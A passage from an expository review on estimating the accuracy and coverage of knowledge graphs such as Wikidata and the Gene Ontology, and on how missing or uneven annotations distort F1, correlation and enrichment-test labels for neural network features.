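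Duplicates are hard to find by checking triples one at a time, because every fact in both entries may be true. The checker has to compare the entries with each other. The sampling approach works for confused entities if the checker judges the link itself. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) adapts the methods for estimating graph accuracy to entity linking.

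### How much does a graph leave out?

Coverage is the share of true instances that the graph records. (Razniewski and colleagues, whose survey is the main guide to the subject, call it recall, a word that has a different meaning in feature scoring.) Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, define it by comparison with an imaginary ideal graph that contains every true statement. If the real graph records $R$ instances, a share $a$ of them is correct, and the true total is $N$, then

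$$\text{coverage} = \frac{aR}{N}$$

A graph that lists 90 items of some kind when 100 exist appears to have 90% coverage. If a tenth of those 90 entries are false, its real coverage is 81%. The survey assumes that every recorded entry is true, so it does not correct for such errors.

$R$ is easy to count, and sampling can estimate $a$. $N$ is hard to determine, because anyone who knew all the true instances could add the missing ones. For some classes, $N$ isn't well defined. The number of islands in a country depends on whether rocks count, and Razniewski and colleagues ask whether eating chocolate should count as one of Einstein's hobbies. They restrict the question to classes with clear boundaries, such as the member states of the United Nations.

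The survey gives no real examples of gaps because such examples tend not to last. Readers of its authors' earlier papers kept completing the entries those papers mentioned.

### Comparison with a fuller source

The most direct way to estimate $N$ is to find a better list, or at least a reliable count. If a text gives the number of winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, a program can compare it with the number of winners in the graph. Razniewski and colleagues use a small example graph that records two awards for Marie Curie. If she received 37, the graph covers 5.4% of them.

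The comparison can mislead if the fuller source also has gaps. It then measures only how much of that source the graph contains, and both may lack the same obscure items.

In the Gene Ontology (GO), annotations supported directly by experiments covered 68% of human protein-coding genes. The first version of PAN-GO, a project that also infers a gene's function from related genes in other species, covered 82%. At least 14% of the genes therefore had a PAN-GO annotation but no experimental one. This comparison doesn't measure how much is missing from both sets.

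When no outside source exists, a program can look for gaps in an entry by comparing it with similar ones. Recoin, a tool described in *SQuIREL*, measures the completeness of Wikidata entries this way. A missing employer would stand out in an astronomer's entry if most other astronomers' entries listed one, but not if editors had left out employers for all astronomers.

### The partial completeness assumption

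Another approach is to assume that if a graph records any value of a relation for an entity, it records all of them. Under this partial completeness assumption, a graph that records one award for Marie Curie records every award she won, but if it records no pets, she may or may not have had some. This is a version of the local closed-world reading described earlier.

The assumption makes coverage easy to estimate for a relation that every member of a class has exactly once. If 950 of 1,000 people have a recorded birthplace, coverage is 95%. The same calculation would be meaningless for spouses, since some people with no recorded spouse may never have married. The assumption also fails when people have several values and editors enter only one. The teaching graph lists Curie as a citizen of Poland and omits her Russian and French citizenships, so the list would wrongly count as complete under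 the assumption.

Programs can do better by combining this rule with other clues, such as whether the entity is famous or whether the number of values has stopped changing between versions. Razniewski and colleagues report tests of such a combination on Wikidata and YAGO, another large general graph. It predicted which entries were complete with an F1 of at least 0.9 for nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was marriage, where it was still hard to tell whether someone had more spouses than the graph recorded.

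Another program predicts which relations every member of a class must have by checking whether the share of entries with a value for the relation changes between subclasses. For example, the share of women with a recorded spouse is higher among royal consorts, so marriage cannot be compulsory for women in general. In tests on the same two graphs, 80% of the relations the program identified as compulsory were correct, but it found only 40% of all compulsory relations.

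### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If they mark seven fish and 40% of the next day's catch carries a mark, the pond holds about $7/0.4 = 17.5$ fish. The equivalent for a graph uses two independent lists of the same class. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members and share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

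Two lists of 600 and 500 castles with 400 in common would give an estimated total of 750. The estimate depends on the lists being independent. If the compilers of both relied on Wikipedia, the overlap would be larger than expected by chance and the estimated total too low, so coverage would seem higher than it is.

For Wikidata, researchers have treated volunteers' edits as repeated catches, on the theory that someone who edits an entry has come across the thing in the real world. If the graph holds $D$ members of a class, the sample of edits has size $n$, and $f_1$ members appear in it only once, the estimate is

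$$\hat N = \frac{D}{1 - f_1/n}$$

If the graph contains 900 castles, and 100 castles appear only once in a sample of 1,000, the estimated total is 1,000 castles and the coverage is 90%. If most castles appeared only once, that would suggest that many others had not yet appeared.

The assumption about edits can fail, because a contributor who adds a whole list at once creates many entries that appear only once, which inflates the estimated total. Researchers have responded to the same problem in crowdsourcing projects by limiting how many new entries they count from any one contributor. In the Wikidata experiments, the estimates approached the known total for five of the eight classes tested. Razniewski and colleagues caution that such tests are hard to judge because the true total is known for so few classes.

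Another statistical clue comes from Benford's law, under which about 30% of quantities such as town populations begin with a 1. If the recorded populations deviate from the expected pattern, a program can calculate the smallest number of towns that would have to be added to restore it. At least that many towns are missing, provided that the real populations follow the law.

### Statements that a list is complete

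Sometimes the compilers of a list state that it is complete. IMDb marks some cast lists this way, and Wikipedia has a similar statement about Argentina's Nobel laureates. Such a statement justifies the closed-world reading for that list alone. If the list of Curie's doctoral students is complete and does not include Louis de Broglie, a program may conclude that he was not one of them. For lists that can grow, such as lists of prizewinners, the statement also needs a date.

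None of these methods works well for missing classes and relations, because there is no agreed list of the concepts a graph ought to have. An ontology's later additions give a rough idea of what it lacked. GO's editors added 768 terms between November 2022 and July 2025, but some were replacements for terms the editors considered badly designed, so the number does not measure how many concepts had been missing.

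### Figures for Wikidata, DBpedia, the Gene Ontology and Swiss-Prot

Published figures for these four references measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other.

| Reference | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | over 120 million entities | Size, 2025 | Zhao and Takeda |
| Film graph from IMDb and Wikidata | 88% ± 4.85 points | Accuracy of 174 random triples, 2019 | Gao and colleagues |
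| DBpedia | 85% | Accuracy of a sample of 9,344 triples, reported in 2026 | Marchesin and colleagues |
| Gene Ontology | 84% | Human protein-coding genes with at least one reviewed annotation, July 2025 | Aleksander and colleagues |
| Gene Ontology | 47% | The same genes, with reviewed annotations in all three aspects, July 2025 | Aleksander and colleagues |
| Swiss-Prot | about 0.4% | UniProt proteins with expert-curated annotations, 2018 | *UniProt* |

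None of these rows gives the accuracy or coverage of Wikidata as a whole. The film graph is partly built from Wikidata but covers a popular subject that other databases also document. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of gaps in Wikidata and describes many entries with few recorded properties and uneven coverage of topics. It also cites evidence that Wikidata reflects the real gender balance of the people it covers, whereas Wikipedia exaggerates the imbalance. An unequal number of entries therefore does not prove that some are missing.

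The DBpedia figure comes from a large sample, but the sample covers only some topics, and its triples come in groups about the same entities. The figure is reasonable evidence that DBpedia contains many errors, but the error rate for a particular kind of triple, such as painters' nationalities, could differ from 15%.

Similar accuracy figures for other graphs cover less of each graph than they appear to. Gao and colleagues report 99% for YAGO, based on a sample of 1,386 triples. They report 91% for NELL, a graph that software extracts from the web, but that sample of 1,860 triples is entirely about sport.

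GO's 84% is a generous measure of coverage because a gene counts if it has even one reviewed annotation, although several of its functions may be undocumented. It also covers only human genes. The average is 78% for vertebrates, 54% for fungi, 49% for bacteria, 43% for plants and 35% for archaea (single-celled organisms). These differences partly reflect how much experimental research has been done on each group.

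The Swiss-Prot figure is old, and it measures how many proteins curators had reached, not how thoroughly they annotated each one. An entry can omit a protein's binding site, for example. Automated systems also supply annotations outside Swiss-Prot, so UniProt may have had information on the other 99.6% of proteins.

Figures like these also apply only to a particular release. While GO's editors added the 768 terms, they removed 4,173 others, about a tenth of the vocabulary. Aleksander and colleagues warn that such changes can alter the results of analyses that use GO, and ask researchers to cite the release they used.

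## How do missing entries change a feature's score and its label?

Under the closed-world reading, a gap in the graph lowers a feature's score. If the graph records half of the true instances of a concept, a feature that tracks the concept perfectly gets an F1 of 0.67 instead of 1. If the graph records 30% of them, the F1 is 0.46. A program may then pick a broader class as the label.

These figures assume that the gaps are random, meaning the graph is equally likely to record any true instance, whether or not the feature is active on it. Real gaps are often uneven, which causes further errors, but random gaps alone are enough to change both scores and labels.

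### The effect of random gaps on each score

Suppose a feature is active on $A$ inputs, the concept truly applies to $P$ inputs, and $T$ inputs belong to both groups. At coverage $c$, the graph labels about $cP$ inputs with the concept, and the feature is active on about $cT$ of those. The expected scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{cT}{A}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{cT}{cP} = \frac{T}{P}, \qquad \text{F1} \approx \frac{2cT}{A + cP}$$

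Precision falls in proportion to coverage. Recall stays the same on average, because missing entries remove the same share of the feature's hits as of all true instances. The F1 formula is approximate because the number of recorded instances varies by chance.

Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled data, in which some positive examples are labelled and the rest are unmarked among the negatives. If the labelled examples are a random selection of the positives, the probability that an example is labelled is a constant times the probability that it is positive. A knowledge graph researcher would call this constant coverage. *Learning gene regulatory networks from only positive and unlabeled data* uses this relationship to train classifiers. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, concludes that under the same random-selection assumption, these data can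 be used to estimate recall but not precision or F1.

Researchers who search for disease genes have the same problem because they test their methods against incomplete lists of known genes. Wang, Wen and Morrison (2024), in *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation*, show that testing against such a list always understates a method's precision if the list contains no false entries. It gives the right recall only if the method finds listed and unlisted genes equally well. They advise against computing F1 from incomplete lists.

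### An example with 10,000 inputs

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 inputs, 200 are true instances of a concept. A feature is active on 190 inputs, and 180 of these are true instances. The table shows the feature's expected scores as coverage falls.

| Coverage | Labelled inputs | Labelled hits | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 180 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
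| 80% | 160 | 144 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 100 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 60 | 54 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

At 30% coverage, 136 of the 190 activations look like errors, but 126 of those are true instances missing from the graph. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the feature responds to many unrelated things.

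For a perfect feature, $A$, $P$ and $T$ are all equal, and the formulas reduce to

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2c}{1+c}, \qquad \text{IoU} = c$$

F1 drops below 0.5 when coverage is under one third. A study that required an F1 of at least 0.5 for a match would therefore usually reject even a perfect feature for a concept with coverage that low.

The last column of the table is the correlation between activations and labels, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. If a share $p$ of all inputs are true instances, random gaps multiply the correlation by

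$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-p)}{1-cp}}$$

For a rare concept, missing entries multiply the correlation by about $\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the coverage, so 50% coverage lowers the correlation by about 29%. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, prove a more general version for yes-or-no predictions that also allows for false labels. In their setting, the correlation computed from incomplete labels is never stronger than the true one.

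An actual graph will differ from these averages. At 30% coverage, the standard deviation of the number of labelled hits in the example is about 6, so precision will usually lie between 0.25 and 0.32. Chance matters more for small concepts. If a concept has only ten true instances among the inputs and the graph records three, recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The graph also has about a 3% chance of recording none of the ten, which has the same effect as a vocabulary gap for those inputs.

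### Broad features lose more than narrow ones

The formula for F1 implies that the same gaps do not lower every feature's score equally. The ratio of the new F1 to the old one is

$$\frac{c\,(A+P)}{A+cP}$$

This ratio is close to $c$ if the feature is active on far more inputs than have the concept, and close to 1 if it is active on far fewer. For example, a feature that is active on 20 of the 200 true instances and on nothing else has an F1 of 0.18 with complete labels and 0.17 at 50% coverage, so the missing labels explain almost none of its low score.

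This difference also affects the choice of a cut-off for counting a feature as active. Suppose a low cut-off makes a feature active on 300 inputs, including 195 of the 200 true instances, and a higher cut-off makes it active on 150 inputs, including 132 true instances. The low cut-off has the better F1 with complete labels, 0.78 against 0.75, but at 30% coverage the high cut-off does, 0.38 against 0.33.

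A program that picks the cut-off with the best F1, as Simon and Zou's does, would switch to the higher cut-off. Recall would then fall from 0.98 to 0.66, and the feature would seem to miss a third of the concept. So random gaps leave recall unchanged only if the cut-off is fixed in advance.

Correlation avoids this problem because the gaps multiply it by the same factor at every cut-off. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.43 at the low cut-off and from 0.76 to 0.41 at the high one, so the low cut-off still scores higher. Ramola and colleagues prove that the gaps do not change the best cut-off for correlation, and show a case in which they change the best cut-off for F1. Correlation loses this advantage when a program compares different labels for one feature, because each concept has its own coverage and therefore its own factor.

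### How a parent class can win

Suppose a feature responds to exactly the texts about capitals, but the graph records only 30% of the capitals. The label "capital" then gets an F1 of 0.46. Suppose also that half of the cities in the inputs are capitals, and that the graph records every city as a city. The label "city" then has a precision of 1, because every activating text is about a recorded city, and a recall of 0.5, because the feature is active on half of the cities. Its F1 is 0.67, so a program that maximises F1 will label the feature "city", even though the feature responds only to capitals.

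The winning score of 0.67 would look respectable in most studies, so it wouldn't alert researchers to the problem. "City" still wins if they use correlation instead. If both classes are rare among the inputs, "city" gets about 0.71 and "capital" about 0.55.

A fully recorded parent class that is $k$ times as large as the true concept gets an F1 of $2/(1+k)$. It scores higher than the true concept when the true concept's coverage is below $1/k$, which is 50% for a parent twice as large and 10% for one ten times as large. A wrong label is therefore more likely to be slightly too broad than far too broad.

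This error occurs because the graph records the parent class, "city", more fully than "capital", and not just because it is missing many capitals. If it also recorded only 30% of all cities, "city" would score 0.38, below the 0.46 for "capital". Class hierarchies tend to create this difference in coverage, because every entry recorded as a capital also counts as a city, but a capital recorded only as a city is missing from the "capital" class.

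The feature in the 10,000-input example has ten false activations, which make its label harder to predict. A fully recorded parent class with 400 instances scores 0.61 if those activations fall outside it and 0.64 if they fall inside. At 50% coverage, the true concept scores 0.62, so the feature gets the true concept's label in the first case and the parent's in the second. At 30% coverage, the parent scores higher in both cases.

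### Enrichment tests and small numbers of hits

Studies of biological models often score a feature by an enrichment test instead of F1. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied this test to SAE features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. For each feature, he used Fisher's exact test to check whether the top 20 genes belonged to recorded categories in the Gene Ontology and four other databases more often than expected by chance. At least one category was significant for 52.4% of the 82,525 Geneformer features and 31.0% of the 24,527 scGPT features.

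The test gives the probability of finding at least $h$ members of a category of size $K$ among $n$ top genes drawn at random from $N$ genes:

$$p = \sum_{j \ge h} \binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

If a feature has 20 top genes out of 10,000 and a category has 100 members, an average of 0.2 top genes would belong to the category by chance. If five do, the p-value is $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is strong evidence that the feature and the category are related.

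If the database records only half of the category, or 50 members, two or three of the five hits are likely to be among them. With two hits, the p-value rises to 0.0044, about 3,500 times the original value.

A p-value of 0.0044 would be significant in a single test, but these studies test many categories for each feature and have to correct for that. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. With 1,000 categories, if only one has a small p-value, that value must be at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, to pass. A larger p-value can pass if enough other categories also have small ones. For example, 0.0044 would pass if 87 other categories had p-values at least as small.

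The table shows what can happen to the five hits when the database records a random half of the category. The last column assumes that no other category has a small p-value.

| Hits still recorded | Probability | p-value | Significant among 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | $3.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | yes |
| 4 | 15% | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | yes |
| 3 | 32% | 0.00013 | no |
| 2 | 32% | 0.0044 | no |
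| 1 | 15% | 0.096 | no |
| 0 | 3% | 1 | no |

The match remains significant only about 18% of the time. Stronger matches can lose more hits and remain significant. If ten of the top genes belonged to the full category and five of them were still recorded, the p-value would be $3.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Random gaps therefore mainly remove matches that depend on a few genes.

When a feature matches several categories, a gap may change its label instead of removing it. Kendiukhov reports 336,067 significant matches between Geneformer features and categories, nearly eight for each feature that has at least one. If the best-matching category is missing half its members, a related category can rank first instead.

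The gaps also complicate comparisons between layers. In Geneformer, the share of features with a significant category falls from 58.6% in the earliest layer to 45.4% in a middle layer, then partly recovers. Kendiukhov suggests that the middle layers carry out more abstract computation, which is harder to map to single ontology terms. Random gaps can affect any layer, but they do more damage where matches are already weak, so they may exaggerate a real difference between layers.

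*Representing Kidney Development Using the Gene Ontology* shows that filling gaps can have a large effect. Curators added annotations and new terms for kidney development, then repeated an earlier analysis of genes with raised or lowered activity. Two enrichment programs found significantly more enriched terms than they had with the old annotations, and most of the significant terms had not been significant before. The gene lists came from an experiment, not from a neural network. Because the curators added both terms and annotations, the result combines the effects of vocabulary gaps and instance gaps.

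### Tests that delete or add labels

Oikarinen and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence on how missing labels affect neurons' scores. They devised two tests to find out which scores distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad.

The Missing Labels Test takes the labels for a neuron's correct concept and deletes each one with a probability of one half. The remaining labels stand for a concept that is too narrow, so a good metric should give a lower score. The Extra Labels Test adds false labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many labels as before. The enlarged set stands for a concept that is too broad, so the score should also fall.

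They rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count the neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric must show this drop for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on average across the settings. It must also pass on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly, for concepts ranging from very common ones to those found in one in 10,000 inputs.

The real neurons came from eight settings. Four used image classifiers trained to recognise objects or scenes, two used models that detect traits of birds, such as wing colour, and two used versions of the language model GPT-2. In most settings, the correct concept was known because the neuron was trained to predict a particular class, trait or word. For neurons in the hidden layers, Oikarinen and colleagues took the concept with the highest IoU as correct.

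The table gives averages for the real neurons, with precision and recall in the sense used so far.

| Metric | Score falls after deleting half the labels | Score falls after doubling the labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% of neurons | 0.0% of neurons | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
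| Correlation on a sample with extra high activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Area under the ROC curve | 52.8% | 99.99% | no |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed, and the other metrics either failed or gave mixed results.

The first column agrees with the formulas for random gaps. Deleting half the labels roughly halves precision, so precision falls for nearly every neuron. Recall does not change on average, but chance differences in which labels are deleted raise it slightly for some neurons and lower it slightly for about half. For the simulated neurons, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and IoU from 1 to 0.5. The correlation for a concept present in 1% of inputs falls to about 0.705, as the formula predicts.

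The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled input activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen unlabelled one. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows that missing labels cause this area to be underestimated. The error is small for rare concepts. A perfect feature for a concept in 1% of inputs still scores 0.997 when half the concept's labels are missing, because the unrecorded instances are a small minority of unlabelled inputs.

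Accuracy behaves similarly. In the 10,000-input example, it drops only from 0.997 to 0.989 at 50% coverage, since most inputs neither activate the feature nor have the concept. The same gaps lower accuracy much more on a balanced sample. Suppose all 20 high painters in a table like d'Aquin and Klochko's belong to one movement and none of the 20 low painters do. If the graph lacks the movement for half of the high painters, classifying painters by whether the graph lists it gets 30 of the 40 right, or 75%. The best of 100 irrelevant properties would reach about the same accuracy by chance.

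After the deletion, F1 fell for only 57% of the output neurons of a scene classifier, one large exception to the average. A strict cut-off for counting a neuron as active would explain this. If a neuron counts as active on far fewer inputs than have the label, its F1 hardly depends on coverage, as with the narrow feature described earlier.

Random deletion and addition are crude models of concepts that are too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real subclasses and parent classes from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy. Replacing a concept with its largest subclass lowered F1 for 92% of neurons, compared with 97% for random deletion. Replacing it with its smallest parent class lowered F1 for 99.8%. So when labels are complete, the correct class almost always has a higher F1 than its parent, and errors like the one about capitals and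 cities arise because the labels are incomplete.

### Why a useful score must react to gaps

If a graph loses half of its "capital" labels at random, its remaining labels match those of a complete graph for a narrower concept that covers only the capitals still labeled. The feature's activations are also the same in both cases, so any score computed only from activations and labels must be the same. A metric that gives a lower score when a label is too narrow must therefore also give a lower score when the graph has gaps. This includes F1, IoU and correlation, which pass the Missing Labels Test.

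Recall and the area under the ROC curve are much less sensitive to gaps, but for the same reason they are poor at rejecting labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues discuss this trade-off for studies that generate pictures of a concept and treat all ordinary pictures as negatives. Because some ordinary pictures also show the concept, they consider insensitivity to missing labels desirable in these studies, but they still advise against relying on such a metric alone.

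Correlation has performed best at choosing between labels for a feature when the data's own labels are reasonably complete. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions to measure how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and F1 and IoU averaged 0.81. They did not repeat this comparison with half the data labels missing.

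A researcher also cannot recognise random gaps from the pattern of scores. At 50% coverage, the feature in the 10,000-input example has a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.62. With complete labels, a broader feature that is active on 380 inputs and catches the same 180 true instances gets the same three scores. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to either check activating inputs that the graph does not label, or estimate the coverage independently and correct the scores for it.

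## How do uneven coverage and false entries create misleading meanings?

Unlike random gaps, which lower a feature's score for the right label, uneven gaps can raise its score for a wrong one. If a graph records some property mainly for the inputs that activate a feature, the property will look like the feature's meaning even when the two are unrelated.

### A feature for fame that appears to mean "married"

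Some features of a painter network like the one d'Aquin and Klochko studied may well track a painter's fame. Suppose one feature is active on exactly the texts about famous painters. In this invented example, 70% of painters are married, whether famous or not, but the graph records 80% of famous painters' marriages and only 5% of other painters' marriages.

| Painters | Texts | Feature active | Married in fact | Recorded as married |
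|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 560 |
| Obscure | 9,000 | 0 | 6,300 | 315 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 875 |

The next table shows how the label "married" scores for this feature under a complete graph, a graph with the same 875 records spread evenly, and the uneven graph.

| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
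| 875 records, spread evenly | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 875 records, mostly for famous painters | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With complete records, the correlation is zero because marriage is unrelated to fame. The uneven records produce an F1 of 0.60, which would count as a match in a study requiring at least 0.5. Unlike random gaps, which can only weaken a correlation, these gaps create one.

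The formulas for random gaps need only a small change to show why. If the graph records a share $c_1$ of the true instances that activate the feature and a share $c_0$ of the other true instances, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c_1 T}{A}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c_1 T}{c_1 T + c_0 (P - T)}$$

where $A$, $P$ and $T$ have the same meanings as before. When $c_1$ and $c_0$ are equal, they cancel out of the recall formula. In the example $c_1$ is 16 times $c_0$, which raises recall from 0.10 to 0.64.

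If the graph has no class for fame, the program can't correctly label a feature that responds to famous people. It will instead choose a property that most people have but that editors enter mainly for the famous, such as a marriage, a school or a burial place. Which property it chooses depends on the editors' habits, not on the network.

Besides fame, article length is a possible cause. DBpedia takes its facts and biographies from Wikipedia, so a painter with a long article may have both a long biography and many recorded facts. A feature that responded only to the length of the text could then match several properties in the graph.

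### Blanks that work as clues

Filling blanks with 0, as d'Aquin and Klochko do, lets a decision tree use the absence of a record directly. Suppose a table built from the graph has a column for each painter's number of children. The column has a number, always one or more, for 18 of the 20 painters with high activation and 4 of the 20 with low activation. Fewer than half the rows are blank, so the column stays in the table.

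Once the blanks become zeros, the test "more than 0.5 children" sorts 34 of the 40 painters correctly, or 85%. The tree seems to show that the feature responds to painters who had children. But the test would be just as accurate if all 40 had had three children each, because it detects whether anyone recorded their children.

Yes-or-no properties have the same problem. In the "French" and "Italian" columns, a painter with no recorded nationality looks the same as one recorded as Dutch.

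Testing the tree on new painters would not expose the mistake. If editors neglect obscure painters in general, the number of children will still predict activation in the new sample. Such a test can detect chance fits, because a coincidence among 40 painters is unlikely to recur among others. An extra column showing whether a value was recorded would not remove the clue, but would make it visible in the tree.

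A property in the materials study may also reflect the state of research more than the physics of the material. For one MEGNet layer, the three properties that the trees for map units used most often include "theoretical", which presumably marks materials known only from calculation. The network's input doesn't include whether anyone has made the material, so the map units may instead respond to a physical property, such as stability, that affects whether it can be made.

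### Which entities get the most attention

A decade earlier, d'Aquin had worked on uneven coverage with Tiddi and Motta. Their paper *Quantifying the Bias in Data Links* (2014) proposed a way to measure it between two linked datasets. The method takes the entities that both datasets contain and identifies the properties and values that the imbalance affects most. They ran it on a wide range of linked datasets.

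The same imbalance can affect feature labels, because only inputs with a link to the graph can contribute to a description. If only the painters in a museum catalogue have links, the program will describe a feature by its behaviour on those painters. The description could be accurate for them but wrong for everyone else.

Utrecht University's *BOLD Profiler* (2022) is an application for detecting bias in Wikidata and similar sources. The project started from the observation that Wikidata has a reputation for reliability but represents facts in a skewed way.

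Gene databases offer more detailed measurements. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) measures how unevenly the Gene Ontology (GO) distributes its annotations among human genes. Its measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and close to 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. The coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew from 32,259 to 185,276. Including genes without any annotations, which these figures leave out, would have made the inequality larger.

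Other databases were even more unequal, with coefficients of 0.68 for protein structures and 0.70 for drug targets. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (2025) also reports consistently high biases in annotations of human proteins.

Haynes and colleagues attribute the growing inequality to a cycle. An experiment produces a list of hundreds of genes, and researchers use GO to interpret it. They then follow up the genes that GO describes, and their results add annotations to those same genes. When Haynes and colleagues simulated several patterns of growth, those that increasingly favoured well-annotated genes best matched the real history. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) likewise finds that researchers drop understudied genes in favour of better-studied ones between finishing an experiment and reporting it.

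Medical importance does not seem to explain which genes researchers study most. Haynes and colleagues found a correlation of −0.003 between the number of publications linking a gene to a disease and the evidence from gene activity in over 41,000 patients. The number of publications correlated only weakly (0.11) with the gene's number of GO annotations. However, gene activity is not the only relevant evidence, since they note that it would not necessarily reflect the importance of a gene such as BRCA1 in breast cancer.

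The neglected genes nevertheless differ systematically from well-studied ones. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* (Maertens, Tran and colleagues, 2020) found that poorly studied cancer genes are more likely to be specific to primates. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) reports that understudied genes also tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues, and suggests that these properties make them harder to study by standard methods.

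This pattern could mislead researchers who interpret gene-activity models such as Geneformer. If a feature responds to highly active genes, its top genes will tend to be well studied, and well-studied genes have many kinds of recorded functions.

### How an enrichment test can find 20 false meanings

Suppose a network covers 10,000 genes, of which 2,000 are well studied. A category truly contains 5% of the genes in each group, or 100 well-studied genes and 400 others. If the database records 60% of the well-studied members but only 5% of the rest, 60 of its 80 recorded members are well-studied genes.

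Now suppose a feature's top 20 genes are a random selection of the well-studied ones, so the feature has no connection to the category. The chance that three or more of the 20 are recorded members is about 2%. An enrichment test that compares the 20 with all 10,000 genes gives three hits a p-value of about 0.0005, which makes the result seem 40 times rarer than it is.

If the database has 1,000 such categories, about 20 will reach three hits. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction won't remove them, because with 20 results at that level its p-value cutoff is 0.001. The feature would get about 20 significant categories, all false. The number would vary more in practice because real categories overlap.

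Comparing the top genes with only the 2,000 well-studied ones gives the correct p-value of 0.02 for three hits, and matches like these no longer pass. The choice of comparison genes, called the background list, is a known weakness in biology. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) name inappropriate background lists among the problems that raise doubts about published results.

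### The same experiments under different releases

Biologists have also rerun old analyses with newer annotations, which shows how much an interpretation can depend on the release. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) tested lists of genes with altered activity in 92 diseases against yearly Gene Ontology releases from 2004 to 2015. *Impact of knowledge accumulation on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) compared annotations from different years on data that included breast cancer cell lines. *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data* (2018) reanalysed 2,573 published gene lists.

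The first two rows of the table come from Tomczak and colleagues, the third from Wadi and colleagues, and the last from the reanalysis of published lists.

| Gene list | Older release | Significant terms | Newer release | Significant terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 2004 | 4 | 2015 | 112 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 2004 | 0 | 2015 | 81 |
| Breast cancer, median cell line | 2010 | 191 | 2016 | 695 |
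| Published lists, average | at publication | 21 | 2018 | 110 |

The influenza list is the clearest case of a misleading result. An infection should produce an immune response, but none of the list's four significant terms in 2004 concerned immunity or the response to a stimulus. A researcher who relied on those terms would have investigated the wrong biological processes.

Tomczak and colleagues traced the history of one missing term. Biologists had known since 1981 that the body produces the signalling protein interferon-gamma during influenza infection, but GO had no term for the response to interferon-gamma until March 2008. This was a vocabulary gap. An instance gap followed, because only 15 genes had the new term until 2011. Two of the 15 were among the 967 genes on the influenza list, and an unrelated list of that size would contain two or more about 15% of the time. By 2012, 87 genes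 had the term, and the term became statistically significant for the influenza list.

They think the extra annotations came from the surge of research after the 2009 influenza pandemic. Publications about influenza rose from 2,824 in 2008 to 5,586 in 2010. The pandemic had thus changed what the gene list appeared to mean, although the list was the same.

Researchers disagree about how unstable such results are in general. Tomczak and colleagues measured overlap as the number of terms significant under both releases divided by the number significant under either. When they combined annotations from 2010 or earlier with the 2015 ontology, the median overlap with the newest results was at most 0.1. But added terms lower this measure even if all the old ones remain. For example, if a new result has 110 terms, including all 21 from the old result, the overlap is only 0.19.

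*Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data* corrects for this by comparing the overlap for each list with the overlap between unrelated lists. By that standard, 53% of the published lists kept a recognisably similar interpretation. The share was 71% for lists up to 10 years old and 38% for lists 12 to 16 years old. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (2025) describes an earlier study that found results were surprisingly stable if similar terms counted as matches.

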